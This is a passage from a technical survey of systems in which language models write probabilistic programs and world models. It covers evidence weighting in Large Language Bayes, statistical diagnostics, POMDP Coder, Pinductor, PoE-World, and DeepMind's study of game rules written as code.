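Saad and colleagues did this without a language model in *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019). They used small languages, each built for one kind of data, such as time series or tables. Each language has a grammar that assigns a prior probability to every possible program. Their algorithm repeatedly replaces part of the current program, then accepts or rejects the change using a rule that accounts for the prior and the fit to the data. They proved that, in the long run, the algorithm visits each program in proportion to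 its posterior probability. This guarantee covers only programs that the grammar can produce.

Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, uses a general-purpose language, Stan, and lets a language model supply the prior. Let t be the user's description, x the data, m a program and z the quantity to predict. Then

p(z | x, t) = Σₘ p(m | x, t) · p(z | x, m), with p(m | x, t) ∝ p(m | t) · p(x | m)

Here p(m | t) is the chance that the language model writes program m for this description. The last factor, p(x | m), is the evidence, the probability that the program gave to the data before seeing them. Nobody can sum over all programs, so Domke samples N of them and gives program n the weight

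wₙ = p(x | mₙ) / (p(x | m₁) + … + p(x | m_N))

The prior drops out of the weight because the sample already reflects it. Programs that the language model is more likely to write appear more often in the sample.

One of Domke's test problems gives 22 days of weather, eight of them rainy, including the last three, and asks whether it will rain tomorrow. One common kind of program gives every day the same unknown chance of rain. With a uniform prior, its evidence is 1 in 7.35 million and its forecast is 0.375. Another kind has one chance of rain after a wet day and another after a dry day. Its evidence is 1 in 459,000, or 16 times higher, and its forecast is 0.667. Weighting the two forecasts by evidence gives 0.65, while a plain average gives 0.52.

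Domke had Llama 3.3 70B write 1,024 programs for this problem, and a third kind received nearly all the weight. Its forecast was 0.793, against 0.573 for a plain average of all the programs. The program with the most weight adds a random term to each day's log-odds of rain. In half of all draws, this term exceeds 10 in absolute value, which corresponds to odds of 22,000 to 1, so rain on many days becomes practically certain or practically impossible. A reader who knows some statistics can see this in one line of the code and might well reject the program for it.

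### When the weights are wrong

The method works only if the evidence is computed correctly, which can be checked by hand for one of Domke's other problems. A user flips a new coin from the US mint 20 times and gets 14 heads. One generated program has a normal prior for the chance of heads, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A second has a normal prior on the log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A third gives heads a chance of about 60%. The probability of 14 heads is 3.7% under the first program, 3.9% under the second and 12.4% under the third, so the third should get about three times the weight of either other program.

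The April 2025 preprint instead gives programs like the second about eleven times the weight of programs like the first, and describes the third as low-scoring. The likely cause is that Stan left out the constant that makes each prior's total probability one, which it can do because drawing samples doesn't require it. Without this constant, programs with wide priors get too much weight. For example, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets about ten times too much weight relative to one with a standard deviation of 0.01. The winning rain program has 21 random terms with very wide priors. If the same constants are missing there, its evidence is too high by more than 30 orders of magnitude, and it may have won for that reason alone. Domke does mention a related but smaller problem, that Stan doesn't rescale priors when a constraint cuts them off.

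Even with the constants in place, the evidence is usually an estimate. Domke computes a lower bound on it, and Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, shows that the bound depends on how a program is written. The test case is a classic data set on exam coaching in eight schools. A program can draw each school's effect directly, as `theta ~ normal(mu, tau)`, or draw a standard normal number `z` and compute `theta = mu + tau * z`. The two versions define the same model, but with a common approximation the second got 6.1 times the weight of the first. With Domke's more accurate procedure, the ratio was 1.9 for the eight schools and 8.9 for an artificial data set with 64 groups. For other kinds of data, the first version got more weight, so neither style is reliable for all data.

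Xu asked six language models for 360 programs. In programs that used one of the two forms, GPT-4o mini always wrote the first and Claude Opus 5 always wrote the second. The weight of a hypothesis can therefore depend on which language model wrote it. To fix this, Xu generates both versions automatically, checks numerically that they are equivalent and keeps the higher bound. For the eight schools, this reduced the error in the first version's evidence from a factor of 2.2 to about 1.5%.

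### When every program omits the same variable

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 tug-of-war programs and none has a variable for injuries. The programs' weights add up to one, which leaves no probability for Kay being hurt. If Kay keeps losing, the weight moves to the program that best explains the losses in another way, perhaps by low effort. More data then increases the probability that the weighted average assigns to the wrong explanation. Sampling more programs helps only if the language model sometimes writes one that includes injuries, and it may take a great many samples. In Domke's hardest problem, about the density of gold along a rod, only 192 of 16,384 programs ran on the smaller data set, and three of those received almost all the weight.

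Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, with Domke among them, studied what to do when no candidate is right. They had a language model write 250 programs for each of three tasks, which were to predict the yearly losses of US counties from wildfires, floods and hurricanes. Each task had data from 20 counties. Weighting by evidence gave a single program between 99.8% and 100% of the weight every time. The alternative, called stacking, leaves out one county at a time and looks for the weights that best predict the missing county from the others:

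maximise Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ · p(xᵢ | the other counties, mₖ)

Stacking, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights, spread the weight over two or three programs but did not improve predictions for ten new counties. The top program's weight fell from 100% to 59%, but the flood score stayed the same to three decimal places. This suggests that the two programs sharing the weight made almost the same predictions. Stacking makes the average look less certain, but it can't add a variable that is missing from all the programs.

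### Showing the language model what doesn't fit

A language model can add what its program is missing if it is shown how the program fails. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) presents a system based on this idea. The system follows Box's loop, a description of how statisticians work, named after George Box. The language model proposes a probabilistic program, an inference engine fits it to the data, and the language model criticises the result and proposes a revision. The system found models about as good as the ones human experts had designed.

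ModelSMC, which Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) present in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, combines revision with weighting. It keeps a population of programs, copies the ones that fit well, drops the ones that don't, and has a language model rewrite some of the survivors using feedback on their performance. In one test, the researchers took a published simulator of how the kidneys regulate potassium and replaced the part for aldosterone, a hormone, with a constant. The data covered four diets, with measurements at five times for each. In all ten runs, most of the weight went to programs with a feedback mechanism much like the one the researchers had removed. The language model may have already known the mechanism, since the simulator dates from 2022 and the biology is much older, so the test is better evidence that the system can restore known science than that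 it can discover new science.

Wahl and colleagues also prove that the weighted population converges to the correct posterior as it grows. The theorem assumes exact evidence and a language model that has some chance of proposing every plausible program. In practice the evidence is an estimate, and the second assumption fails when the language model never proposes a variable that a plausible program needs.

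The population didn't improve the fit either. A version of ModelSMC that revises one program at a time, much as Li, Fox and Goodman's system does, had the better median score on all three tasks, including 36.5 against 42.9 on the kidney task, where lower is better. A population instead helps by showing which mechanisms the data support. When asked to improve a standard model of a nerve cell, the system ranked a particular slow potassium current first in nine of ten runs, though the data didn't determine which second current should go with it.

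### Errors that reading the code won't reveal

Suppose a shop sells an average of four umbrellas a day, and a program models daily sales with a Poisson distribution, the textbook choice for counts. The code runs and looks correct, but under this distribution, a day with 15 or more sales should occur about once in 50,000 days. If the shop has several such days a year, the program is wrong, and only a comparison with the data will show it. One such comparison is a posterior predictive check, in which statisticians simulate new data from the fitted program and see whether the real data look like a typical simulation.

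*Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng et al., 2026) found that between 15% and 47% of the runnable programs that language models wrote from neutral descriptions had errors of this statistical kind. Unit tests, which checked only that a program ran and returned numbers of the right shape, caught none of them. The researchers then built 200 test cases with known errors. A combination of predictive checks and other diagnostics caught 62% of these errors, 78% when the researchers also fitted a small library of standard models for comparison, and 88% when they used the correct program as a reference. The false alarm rate was 2% in each case.

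The diagnostics also helped language models repair their programs. When GPT-5.1 received only a general warning that its program might be wrong, it fixed 4 of 12 errors that were invisible in the code. When told which feature of the data didn't fit, it fixed 11. Telling a language model that all unit tests had passed could make it fix fewer errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 9 of 12 after the general warning but only 3 after being told that the tests had passed. These numbers are small, but diagnostics still helped more than unit tests when Xu and colleagues pooled the results from all the language models they tested.

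Omitted variables are harder to catch. The diagnostics caught almost every missing variable when the correct program was available as a reference, but someone who has that program already knows what is missing. In the umbrella shop example, the obvious repair is to replace the Poisson distribution with one that allows more day-to-day variation. The new program would reproduce the spread of sales and could pass the predictive check, but it would still forecast the same sales for rainy and sunny days because it has no variable for the weather.

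## Fitting programs to noisy and partly hidden environments: POMDP Coder and PoE-World

An agent can also plan with a probabilistic program as its simulator. WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS are badly suited to learning such a program because they check whether a program reproduces each recorded step. If the key in the locked room sometimes slips, the recordings soon contain two different results for the same state and action, and no deterministic program can reproduce both.

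### Scoring a program when outcomes vary

One might accept the program with the most matches instead of requiring a perfect score, but this can favour the wrong program. Take the earlier example of two slips in twenty turns, and three programs that differ only in how often the key slips:

| Chance of a slip in the program | Expected matches | Coverage | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 90% | 0 |
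| 1 in 10 (correct) | 82% | 100% | 0.0015 |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 100% | 0.00000095 |

The program in which the key never slips gets the most matches. The correct program draws its own random numbers, so its slips rarely fall on the same turns as the recorded slips. It matches a turn with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Coverage is the share of recorded outcomes that the program could have produced. It is lower for the program without slips, but the same for the other two. Likelihood is the probability that the program gives to the whole record, here 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² for the correct program. This is almost 1,600 times higher than the likelihood for the program with a 50% slip rate. However, a single outcome with probability zero makes the likelihood of the whole record zero, even if the program is otherwise excellent. Systems that use likelihood therefore need to give every outcome at least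 a little probability.

### Four programs for a world the agent can't fully see

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts without seeing the whole state. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced POMDP Coder, in which a language model writes a POMDP as four short programs. Two of them compute transitions and rewards, as usual. The initial state program would, in the locked room, pick at random which of the two keys fits. The observation program would return what the robot sees, including the door but not which key fits.

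Curtis and colleagues explain the method with Tiger, a classic problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. The observation program, written in Pyro, a probabilistic programming library for Python, amounts to this:

```python
def observe(state, action):
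    if action != LISTEN:
        return NOTHING
    correct = pyro.sample("correct", Bernoulli(0.85))
    return state.tiger_door if correct else state.other_door
```

If the agent hears the tiger on the left twice, the probability that it is there rises from 50% to 85% and then to 97%.

The language model receives a description of the task, code that defines the states, actions and observations, and examples from ten human demonstrations. The demonstrations don't have to be good, because the system learns how the world works rather than how to act. It holds back some of the data as a test set and scores each program by coverage. Pyro can't generally calculate whether an outcome is possible, so the system runs the program repeatedly and counts a recorded outcome as a failure if it never appears. The system uses Thompson sampling, as WorldCoder does, to choose which program to repair, and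 allows up to 25 repairs. Each repair request shows the language model real outcomes that its program never produced, along with outcomes that the program did produce.

Curtis and colleagues also tried scores that compare whole distributions, but found that these led to more overfitting and gave the language model less understandable feedback. They acknowledge that coverage indirectly rewards programs that are too broad. In Tiger, a program in which listening is right only 60% of the time has the same coverage as the correct program. An agent using the 60% program would need to hear the tiger on the same side nine times, instead of twice, to be 97% sure it is there.

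The method also assumes that the agent learns the hidden states after each episode. For instance, someone would have to tell the robot afterwards which key fitted. Otherwise there would be no recorded states to test the transition program against. A simulator can supply these states without extra work. In the real world, Curtis and colleagues write, getting them takes human labelling, a full exploration of the area after the episode, or cameras that see what the agent couldn't.

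POMDP Coder was tested in simulation on Tiger, five modified Minigrid tasks, and a rock-sampling problem, with five learning runs of ten episodes each. It matched or outperformed every other learning method on all seven. The others included a language model that chose actions directly, a policy copied from the demonstrations, and tables of how often each outcome had occurred. Both practice and demonstrations helped. Without practice, the agent walked into lava, because the demonstrations hadn't shown that lava is fatal. It often failed to learn what a key does when it had no demonstrations, because random actions rarely use one.

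Transition programs, which describe the rules of movement, reached full coverage on every task after an average of five or fewer candidates. Initial state programs were much harder to get right. In the lava task, the language model wrote about 23 candidates on average, and coverage on the test data was only 56%. In the task with a locked door, coverage was 88% on the training data but 24% on the test data, which suggests that the programs described the particular starting positions in the demonstrations rather than the full range.

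Curtis and colleagues also had Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, find and pick up an apple. The apple was always on one of three cabinets in a small room, or on one of five round tables in a lobby with more than twenty pieces of furniture. From ten demonstrations in each place, the language model wrote a program that put the apple on top of the right kind of furniture. With a hand-written program that treated every location as equally likely, the robot succeeded in all ten runs in the small room and eight of ten in the lobby, with average rewards of 0.68 and 0.40. The reward shrinks by 2% with each step, so 0.68 corresponds to about 19 steps. Curtis and colleagues report that the learned program made the search more efficient and accurate, but in the small room it could only make the search faster, because the robot already succeeded in every run with the hand-written program.

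### Learning without the hidden states

A successor called Pinductor doesn't need anyone to reveal the hidden states. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, replaced coverage with a score based on likelihood, which they compute from observations alone. The system draws guesses of the hidden state from a candidate's initial state program, ten of them in Minigrid. It moves each guess forward with the transition program and the recorded action, and then uses the observation program to predict what the agent should see. A guess whose prediction is at distance d from the real observation gets the weight

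w = e^(−d/κ), with κ = 0.2 in Minigrid

A perfect prediction has a weight of 1. One that gets only the agent's direction wrong is at distance 1 and has a weight of e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. At each step, the system resamples the guesses in proportion to their weights. A candidate's score is the average log weight under this belief, summed over the steps. Language models usually write deterministic observation programs, which would give most of the record zero likelihood without these gradual weights.

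Six and colleagues compared Pinductor with POMDP Coder, using Qwen 3.6 Plus to write the programs for both, and with the third version of Dreamer. All three started from the same demonstrations. The systems that write programs then played three episodes, and Dreamer played 1,000. The average rewards were:

| Task | POMDP Coder (gets hidden states) | Pinductor | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the corner with the goal | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
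| Cross the lava | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Unlock the door | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Four rooms | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Stack six blocks | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Minesweeper, easy | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

Pinductor did about as well as POMDP Coder except on the task with blocks. Refinement and practice accounted for most of the agent's success in some tasks. The agent crossed the lava in 8% of episodes when it used the language model's first program unchanged, and in 83% with the full method.

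The block task shows where likelihood stops helping. A gripper moves along three columns of blocks and sees only the column it is at. The task has only 423,360 combinations of reachable state and action, so Six and colleagues could compare every program with the true rules on all of them. In 19 of the 30 test episodes, the agent used a program that was exactly right, and its average reward was 0.257, almost the same as with the true rules. In the other 11, the program had one error, and the agent never earned any reward. A gripper that tries to move past the end of the row should stay where it is, but these programs moved it to the other end.

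Such a program still got 83% of the combinations right. The demonstrations came from an optimal solver that never pushed the gripper against the edge, so both versions of the rule had the same likelihood. Practice could have distinguished the two versions but often didn't. In three of the ten runs, the agent started with a correct program and the language model introduced the error during later refinement.

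An error in the lava task was nearly harmless. Half of the runs ended with a program in which the agent can't enter lava, but in the real task it can, and doing so ends the episode. The average reward was 0.46 with these programs and 0.51 with exact ones. Walking into lava is never the best move under either rule, so a planner avoids it. The gripper error, by contrast, creates a shortcut that doesn't exist in the real task, and the planner keeps trying to take it. Six and colleagues conclude that an error is harmless if it overrates an action that still isn't the best one, but makes planning fail if it makes a bad action look best.

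### Multiplying small programs together

POMDP Coder and Pinductor write one program for all the rules of movement. In a video game with many kinds of objects, that program would have to be long, and a search that replaces whole programs would have trouble getting every part right at once. PoE-World, the system that Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) present in a paper of the same name, instead combines hundreds of small programs, called experts. The name stands for a product of programmatic experts. Each expert i turns the history of observations and actions into a distribution pᵢ over the next observation, and the combined prediction is

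p(next | history) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(next | history)^θᵢ

where θᵢ is a learned weight. Suppose an enemy can move left, stay or move right. One expert gives these outcomes the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and has weight 2. Another gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and has weight 1. The products are

- left: 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128
- stay: 0.1² × 0.6 = 0.006
- right: 0.1² × 0.2 = 0.002

Dividing by their sum, 0.136, gives about (0.94, 0.04, 0.01). A weighted average of the same experts would give (0.60, 0.27, 0.13). A product is often sharper than an average because an outcome gets a low overall probability if any heavily weighted expert gives it a low one. An expert has no effect if its weight is 0 or if it gives every outcome the same probability.

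The language model, GPT-4o, doesn't write these distributions itself. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that it was much better at writing ordinary deterministic code, so an expert simply sets a value:

```python
if action == "FIRE" and player.touches(platform):
    player.velocity_y = -6
```

The system converts this into a distribution with a peak at −6 and a little probability everywhere else, so no observation has zero likelihood. If the condition doesn't hold, the expert's prediction is uniform. To make the calculation feasible, the system predicts each attribute of each object separately and assumes that the attributes are independent given the history.

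PoE-World also has no separate program for hidden states. If an expert depends on how long the player has been falling, it can compute that from past observations. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose this design because a new hidden variable would change the inputs of every expert, whereas experts that take the history as input can be added one at a time.

### Fitting the weights

The system chooses the weights that give the recorded observations the highest likelihood. For one observation o, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to an expert's weight is

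log pᵢ(o) − Σₓ p(x) · log pᵢ(x)

which compares the log probability that the expert gave to the real outcome with the average that the combined model expects. In the example, the slope for the expert with weight 2 is +0.12 each time the enemy moves left and −1.96 each time it does anything else. These cancel out if the enemy moves left 16 times in 17, or about 94% of the time, which is also the combined prediction. If the enemy moves left less often than that, the fit reduces the weight.

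The L-BFGS optimiser adjusts all the weights together, with a penalty that keeps them small. The system deletes experts whose weight is below 0.01 and repeats the whole process when new observations arrive. Much of the correction that WorldCoder gets by asking for a rewrite therefore comes from adjusting weights. If GPT-4o writes a wrong rule, that rule's weight falls and the system deletes it while keeping the others.

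The experts can't reproduce the physics of an Atari game exactly, so they give some probability to impossible scenes, such as a player standing partly inside the floor. GPT-4o therefore also writes hard constraints. In Montezuma's Revenge, there are four: the player's feet line up with the top of a platform or of a conveyor belt, or the player's body lines up with the centre of a ladder or of a rope. An observation that satisfies none of them gets a probability of zero. Piriyakulkij and colleagues require only one because a player climbing down a ladder can overlap the platform. The system ignores the constraints while fitting the weights because the optimiser works with gradients.

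### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

For each game, the system received a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames that showed the basic mechanics rather than good play. The Montezuma's Revenge demonstration never earned a point. The agent then practised for at most 3,000 steps. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also made an altered version of each game from familiar objects and gave the system no demonstrations for these versions. The altered Pong had three balls and three opponents, and the altered Montezuma's Revenge had a new layout.

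| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21, so PoE-World still lost heavily. PPO overtook it only after more than a million steps, but then became far better. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the agent collected the first key. This takes at least 100 actions, and PPO never managed it.

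The planner contributed to this result as well as the world model. It aims for a particular object, such as the key, and uses the distance to it as a guide, while PPO has to find the reward without that guide. WorldCoder, which also scored 0, is a fairer comparison because it used the same planner and had the same $20 budget for language model calls. The score of 100 allows three planning runs for each world model. Only 5 of 9 individual runs reached the key.

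PoE-World's predictions were often wrong. In randomly chosen frames of Montezuma's Revenge, it predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time and individual attributes of moving objects 76% of the time, compared with 10% and 58% for WorldCoder. The whole-observation scores are lower because every attribute must be correct. If errors were independent, four attributes that were each right 76% of the time would all be right about 33% of the time. The agent can succeed despite these errors because it replans along the way. It first finds a route from object to object, and if a step fails in the real game, it updates the world model and looks for another route.

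Without the hard constraints, the success rate dropped from 5 of 9 to 2 of 9, but accuracy barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.30. In the altered game, the success rate dropped from 4 of 9 to 2 of 9 and accuracy stayed at 0.43. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that the constraints keep wrong predictions plausible enough for a long plan, without correcting them. The evidence is thin because, if the constraints had no effect, a drop at least as large as 5 to 2 would still occur by chance about one time in six.

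### One life in a dangerous world

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces OneLife, which applies the same kind of product to Crafter, a survival game with many more rules. Crafter has zombies, tools and crafting, and its creatures move at random. OneLife learns from a single episode, without rewards or goals. A language model explores the game, instructed to discover how it works, and another step turns each observed change into a small program called a law.

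Each law has a precondition and an effect. The law for crafting a pickaxe, for example, applies only when the player tries to make one, and predicts only the attributes that crafting it changes. The product for each attribute includes only the laws that apply at that step, and a law's weight depends only on the steps where it applied. In PoE-World, by contrast, irrelevant experts stay in the product with uniform predictions, and Khan and colleagues argue that this makes fitting noisy in a complex world.

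Khan and colleagues tested whether each world model ranks the true next state above several that break the rules, such as one where a character teleports. OneLife put the true state first only 18.7% of the time. The same laws scored 13.0% without fitted weights and 10.8% with PoE-World's fitting method, while random guessing scored 8.5%. WorldCoder scored 0%, as one would expect of a deterministic program that rarely gets every detail right. OneLife did better than PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios.

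The model did better on a coarser test of planning. In three scenarios, Khan and colleagues simulated a good plan and a poor one, such as crafting a sword before fighting zombies or attacking them immediately. The model ranked the good plan higher each time, though random guessing would do the same one time in eight.

### When random events depend on each other

PoE-World and OneLife both predict each attribute independently. Suppose a key opens a lock 90% of the time, and the lock clicks exactly when it opens. A model that gives each event a 90% chance but draws them separately will simulate one without the other 18% of the time, so a planner using it would prepare for situations that can't happen.

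*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in simulated businesses, where customer numbers, sales and profit vary together. A language model writes code for the predictable changes, such as paying for a new oven. For the random variables, it proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The system then revises the arrows using the data and the language model's estimate of how plausible each diagram is. Small neural networks supply the probabilities.

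In a coffee shop simulation, agents managed stock and prices for 50 days. The average final budget was 9,951 with the full method and 4,853 without a diagram, when the model predicted the random variables independently. Poor diagrams lowered it further, to 1,670 when the search started from random arrows without the language model's help and to 988 when the variables formed a chain in random order.

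### Reading four thousand lines

PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of code and captures how platforms and ladders limit the player's movement. WorldCoder's model has fewer than 100 lines, so a person can read it in a few minutes and find its errors. It lets the player fly around the map, and some of WorldCoder's programs include bullets that the game doesn't have.

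Each of PoE-World's experts is short enough to read, but reading one doesn't reveal what the whole model predicts. In one expert, pressing the jump button on a platform sets the vertical velocity to −6. Whether the model predicts −6 depends on the expert's weight, which isn't visible in its code, and on every other expert that applies to the same attribute. Editing the model is also harder, because the system fitted all the weights together, and deleting one expert can leave the others too strong or too weak. A person who wants to know why the player fell through a floor can still list the experts that were active at that moment, which isn't possible with a neural predictor. OneLife's preconditions shorten this list.

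CASSANDRA divides the model differently. Its coffee shop diagram is easy to read, and anyone could notice the false link it shows between the stocks of coffee and milk. But the probabilities behind each arrow are stored in neural network weights.

### Where the symbols come from

These systems need their input as objects and attributes, and people did much of the work to supply it. PoE-World gets its objects from OCAtari, a tool that reads their positions from the game's memory. The tool was unreliable, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues corrected it by hand for each game. They say they tested only two games because doing this for the whole Atari collection wasn't feasible. Khan and colleagues rebuilt Crafter so that a single structured text contains everything needed to compute the next state. For the apple search, Curtis and colleagues scanned the empty room beforehand, put up printed markers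 so that the robot could locate itself, and used a separate neural network to recognise objects.

Language models also rely on what the symbols mean. When Six and colleagues replaced the names of environments and objects with uninformative labels, Pinductor's performance fell. With no written description of the task, its average reward for crossing the lava dropped from 0.59 to 0. *Mind-Studio* (2026), a system that writes a single Python program for a partly observable game, gives the language model a file with the game's layout and sometimes its background and goal.

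In POMDP Coder, people also define what a state contains. If they leave out, for example, which key the robot is holding, the language model can't add it during repair, because its programs have to use that definition.

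## Writing the rules of board and card games: the Google DeepMind study

Board and card games have written rules, and their positions are easy to describe in symbols. But they also have opponents, and often cards that only one player can see. Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted their study of these games in October 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In their system, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the rules of a game as a Python program, and Monte Carlo tree search uses the program to choose moves.

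### From five random games to a program

The language model receives the written rules and recordings of five games in which the players moved at random. It writes functions that return the legal moves, the next state, what each player observes, the rewards, and whose turn it is (or a special value if the game is over). The functions follow the format of OpenSpiel, a library of games for research, which treats chance as an extra player whose moves are dice rolls and card deals. The recordings therefore supply each roll or deal as a move, and the program only has to compute its result, which is fixed. This makes a program for a game of chance as easy to test as one for a deterministic game.

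Each recorded step becomes a set of tests, and transition accuracy is the share that the program passes. Lehrach and colleagues compared two ways of refining the program within a budget of 500 calls. One puts every failure into a single continuing conversation, and the other is a tree search that uses REx, as WorldCoder does. They report that tree search did better, but their own results differed little between the two methods for games without hidden information. Backgammon took about 17 calls with tree search and 13 in conversation, while Connect Four took 2 and 3. They used tree search for the rest of the study because it can return to an earlier version of the program.

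In five of the ten games, both players can see the full state of the game: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon and two variants made for the study. One variant is tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board with four in a row to win. The other is a small chess game in which a general, infantry and cavalry move in unfamiliar ways. The test set had 10,000 transitions from 100 new matches, in which each player either moved at random or used tree search with the true rules. The generated programs predicted 99.93% of the transitions correctly in backgammon and all of them in the other four games.

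### Guessing the hidden cards

The other five games hide some information from the players. One is gin rummy, and another is Leduc poker, a poker game with a six-card deck. In bargaining, two players divide a pool of items, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other player. The last two games, Quadranto and Hand of War, were new. In Quadranto, two players hunt each other on a four-by-four grid and see only which quarter of the grid the other is in. In Hand of War, players choose cards from a hidden hand of three, and the higher card wins.

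In these games, the tree search starts each simulation from a guess at the hidden state and pools the results of all guesses that look the same to the player. The language model also writes the inference function that makes these guesses. This function returns a complete list of moves by all players, along with the deal. A test replays the list in the generated program and checks that the player's observations and actions match the recording.

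A match is meant to show that the guessed history could have happened, but it doesn't show how likely the history is. Suppose two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. You hold the queen, and your opponent bets another chip. You can fold, or call by adding a chip and comparing cards. Compared with folding, calling gains you three chips if your opponent has the jack and loses you one if they have the king. If this opponent always bets with the king but only one time in ten with the jack, the probability of the jack is 0.1 / 1.1, or 1/11, and calling loses 0.64 chips on average. An inference function passes every test whichever of the two cards it picks, because both are possible. One that picks the jack half the time makes calling look like an average gain of one chip, and one that always picks the jack makes it look like a gain of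 three.

Even a perfect inference function would choose the jack half the time in this example. The study's definition assumes that other players pick uniformly among their legal moves, so a bet would reveal nothing about the card. Lehrach and colleagues argue that knowing which states are possible is already very informative, since few hidden states fit what a player has seen. This argument works well for Quadranto, where the opponent can be on at most four squares, but less well for poker, where much of the skill lies in judging what a bet means. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* uses a hand-built game to demonstrate that tests can also miss an inference function that guesses wrongly in rare situations.

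Neural networks that guess hidden cards learn from a score based on the probabilities they assign. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) trains one for dou dizhu, a card game for three players, to predict who holds each unseen card. The score is the log of the probability the network gave to the real holder. In the queen example, a network that gives the king 91% would score better over many games than one that gives it 50%. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) also trains a network to sample hidden states in proportion to their probability. Such networks need many games in which the hidden cards are recorded, whereas the language model wrote its inference functions from five.

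The printed tests don't fully establish that a guess is possible either, because they never check that the guessed moves are legal. For example, one bargaining program in the paper lists the possible deals, and in nearly all of them the whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player. But its inference function picks the opponent's value for each type of item at random from 0 to 10. If the pool has one item of the first type, two of the second and three of the third, only 14 of the 1,331 possible combinations make the pool worth 10 points, and the average is 30. The function still passes the tests, because a player never sees the opponent's values.

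### When the hidden cards are never revealed

The recordings described so far included the hidden cards, a setting Lehrach and colleagues call open deck. POMDP Coder also relied on learning the hidden states afterwards. In the harder closed-deck setting, the recordings contain only what one player saw and did.

The method for this setting uses an idea from autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. The inference function acts as the encoder, turning a player's observations into a full history of moves. The world model acts as the decoder, replaying that history to produce observations. The two programs pass if these observations match the original ones. A further test plays random moves to check that the game runs without errors and ends within 1,000 steps.

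The two programs can be consistent without describing the game. For example, the encoder could store each observation in a made-up card deal, and the decoder could read it back out. An ordinary autoencoder prevents this copying by forcing the data through a narrow layer. The closed-deck method instead relies on the written rules and the required functions to steer the language model towards a real game.

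A history that passes also gives a lower bound on the likelihood of the world model. Let o be the player's observations, h any full history and h̃ the guessed one. Then

p(o) = Σₕ p(o | h) · p(h) ≥ p(o | h̃) · p(h̃) = p(h̃)

The sum can't be smaller than one of its terms, and p(o | h̃) is 1 because the guessed history reproduces the observations exactly. (The paper has the inequality the wrong way round.) In the three-card game, a player gets the king with probability 1/3. The guess "I have the king and my opponent has the queen" has a lower probability, 1/6.

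*Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026), a slide deck by one of the study's co-authors, illustrates the bound with a game that uses a four-sided die. A program with a six-sided die can reproduce every recorded roll, but gives each one a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/4. After ten rolls, the correct program's likelihood is about 58 times higher. The refinement process counts only passed tests and errors, not likelihood, so both programs would get a perfect score.

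The paper includes a closed-deck bargaining program whose inference function always gives the opponent the values 3, 3 and 4, for reproducibility according to a comment in the code. Closed-deck bargaining programs passed all their training tests, but their inference functions passed only 67% of the tests from new games. In Leduc poker and Quadranto, that pass rate stayed above 95%. All five games needed at least as many calls with a closed deck as with an open one. The average rose from 6 to 99 for Quadranto and from 144 to 338 for Hand of War.

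### Playing against Gemini 2.5 Pro

The agent ran 1,000 simulations before each move. Its main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, which was given the same rules and five recordings. By the study's count, the agent beat or matched this opponent in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of War. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote the programs, is a 2025 model well behind the best models of late 2026.

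Many of the wins were forfeits. The players weren't told which moves were legal, and an illegal move lost the game at once. These are the results for the seven games that end in a win, a loss or a draw, over 200 matches each:

| Game | Won | Drawn | Lost | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
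| Larger tic-tac-toe | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Small chess | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Quadranto | 166 | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of War | 68 | 14 | 118 | 16 |

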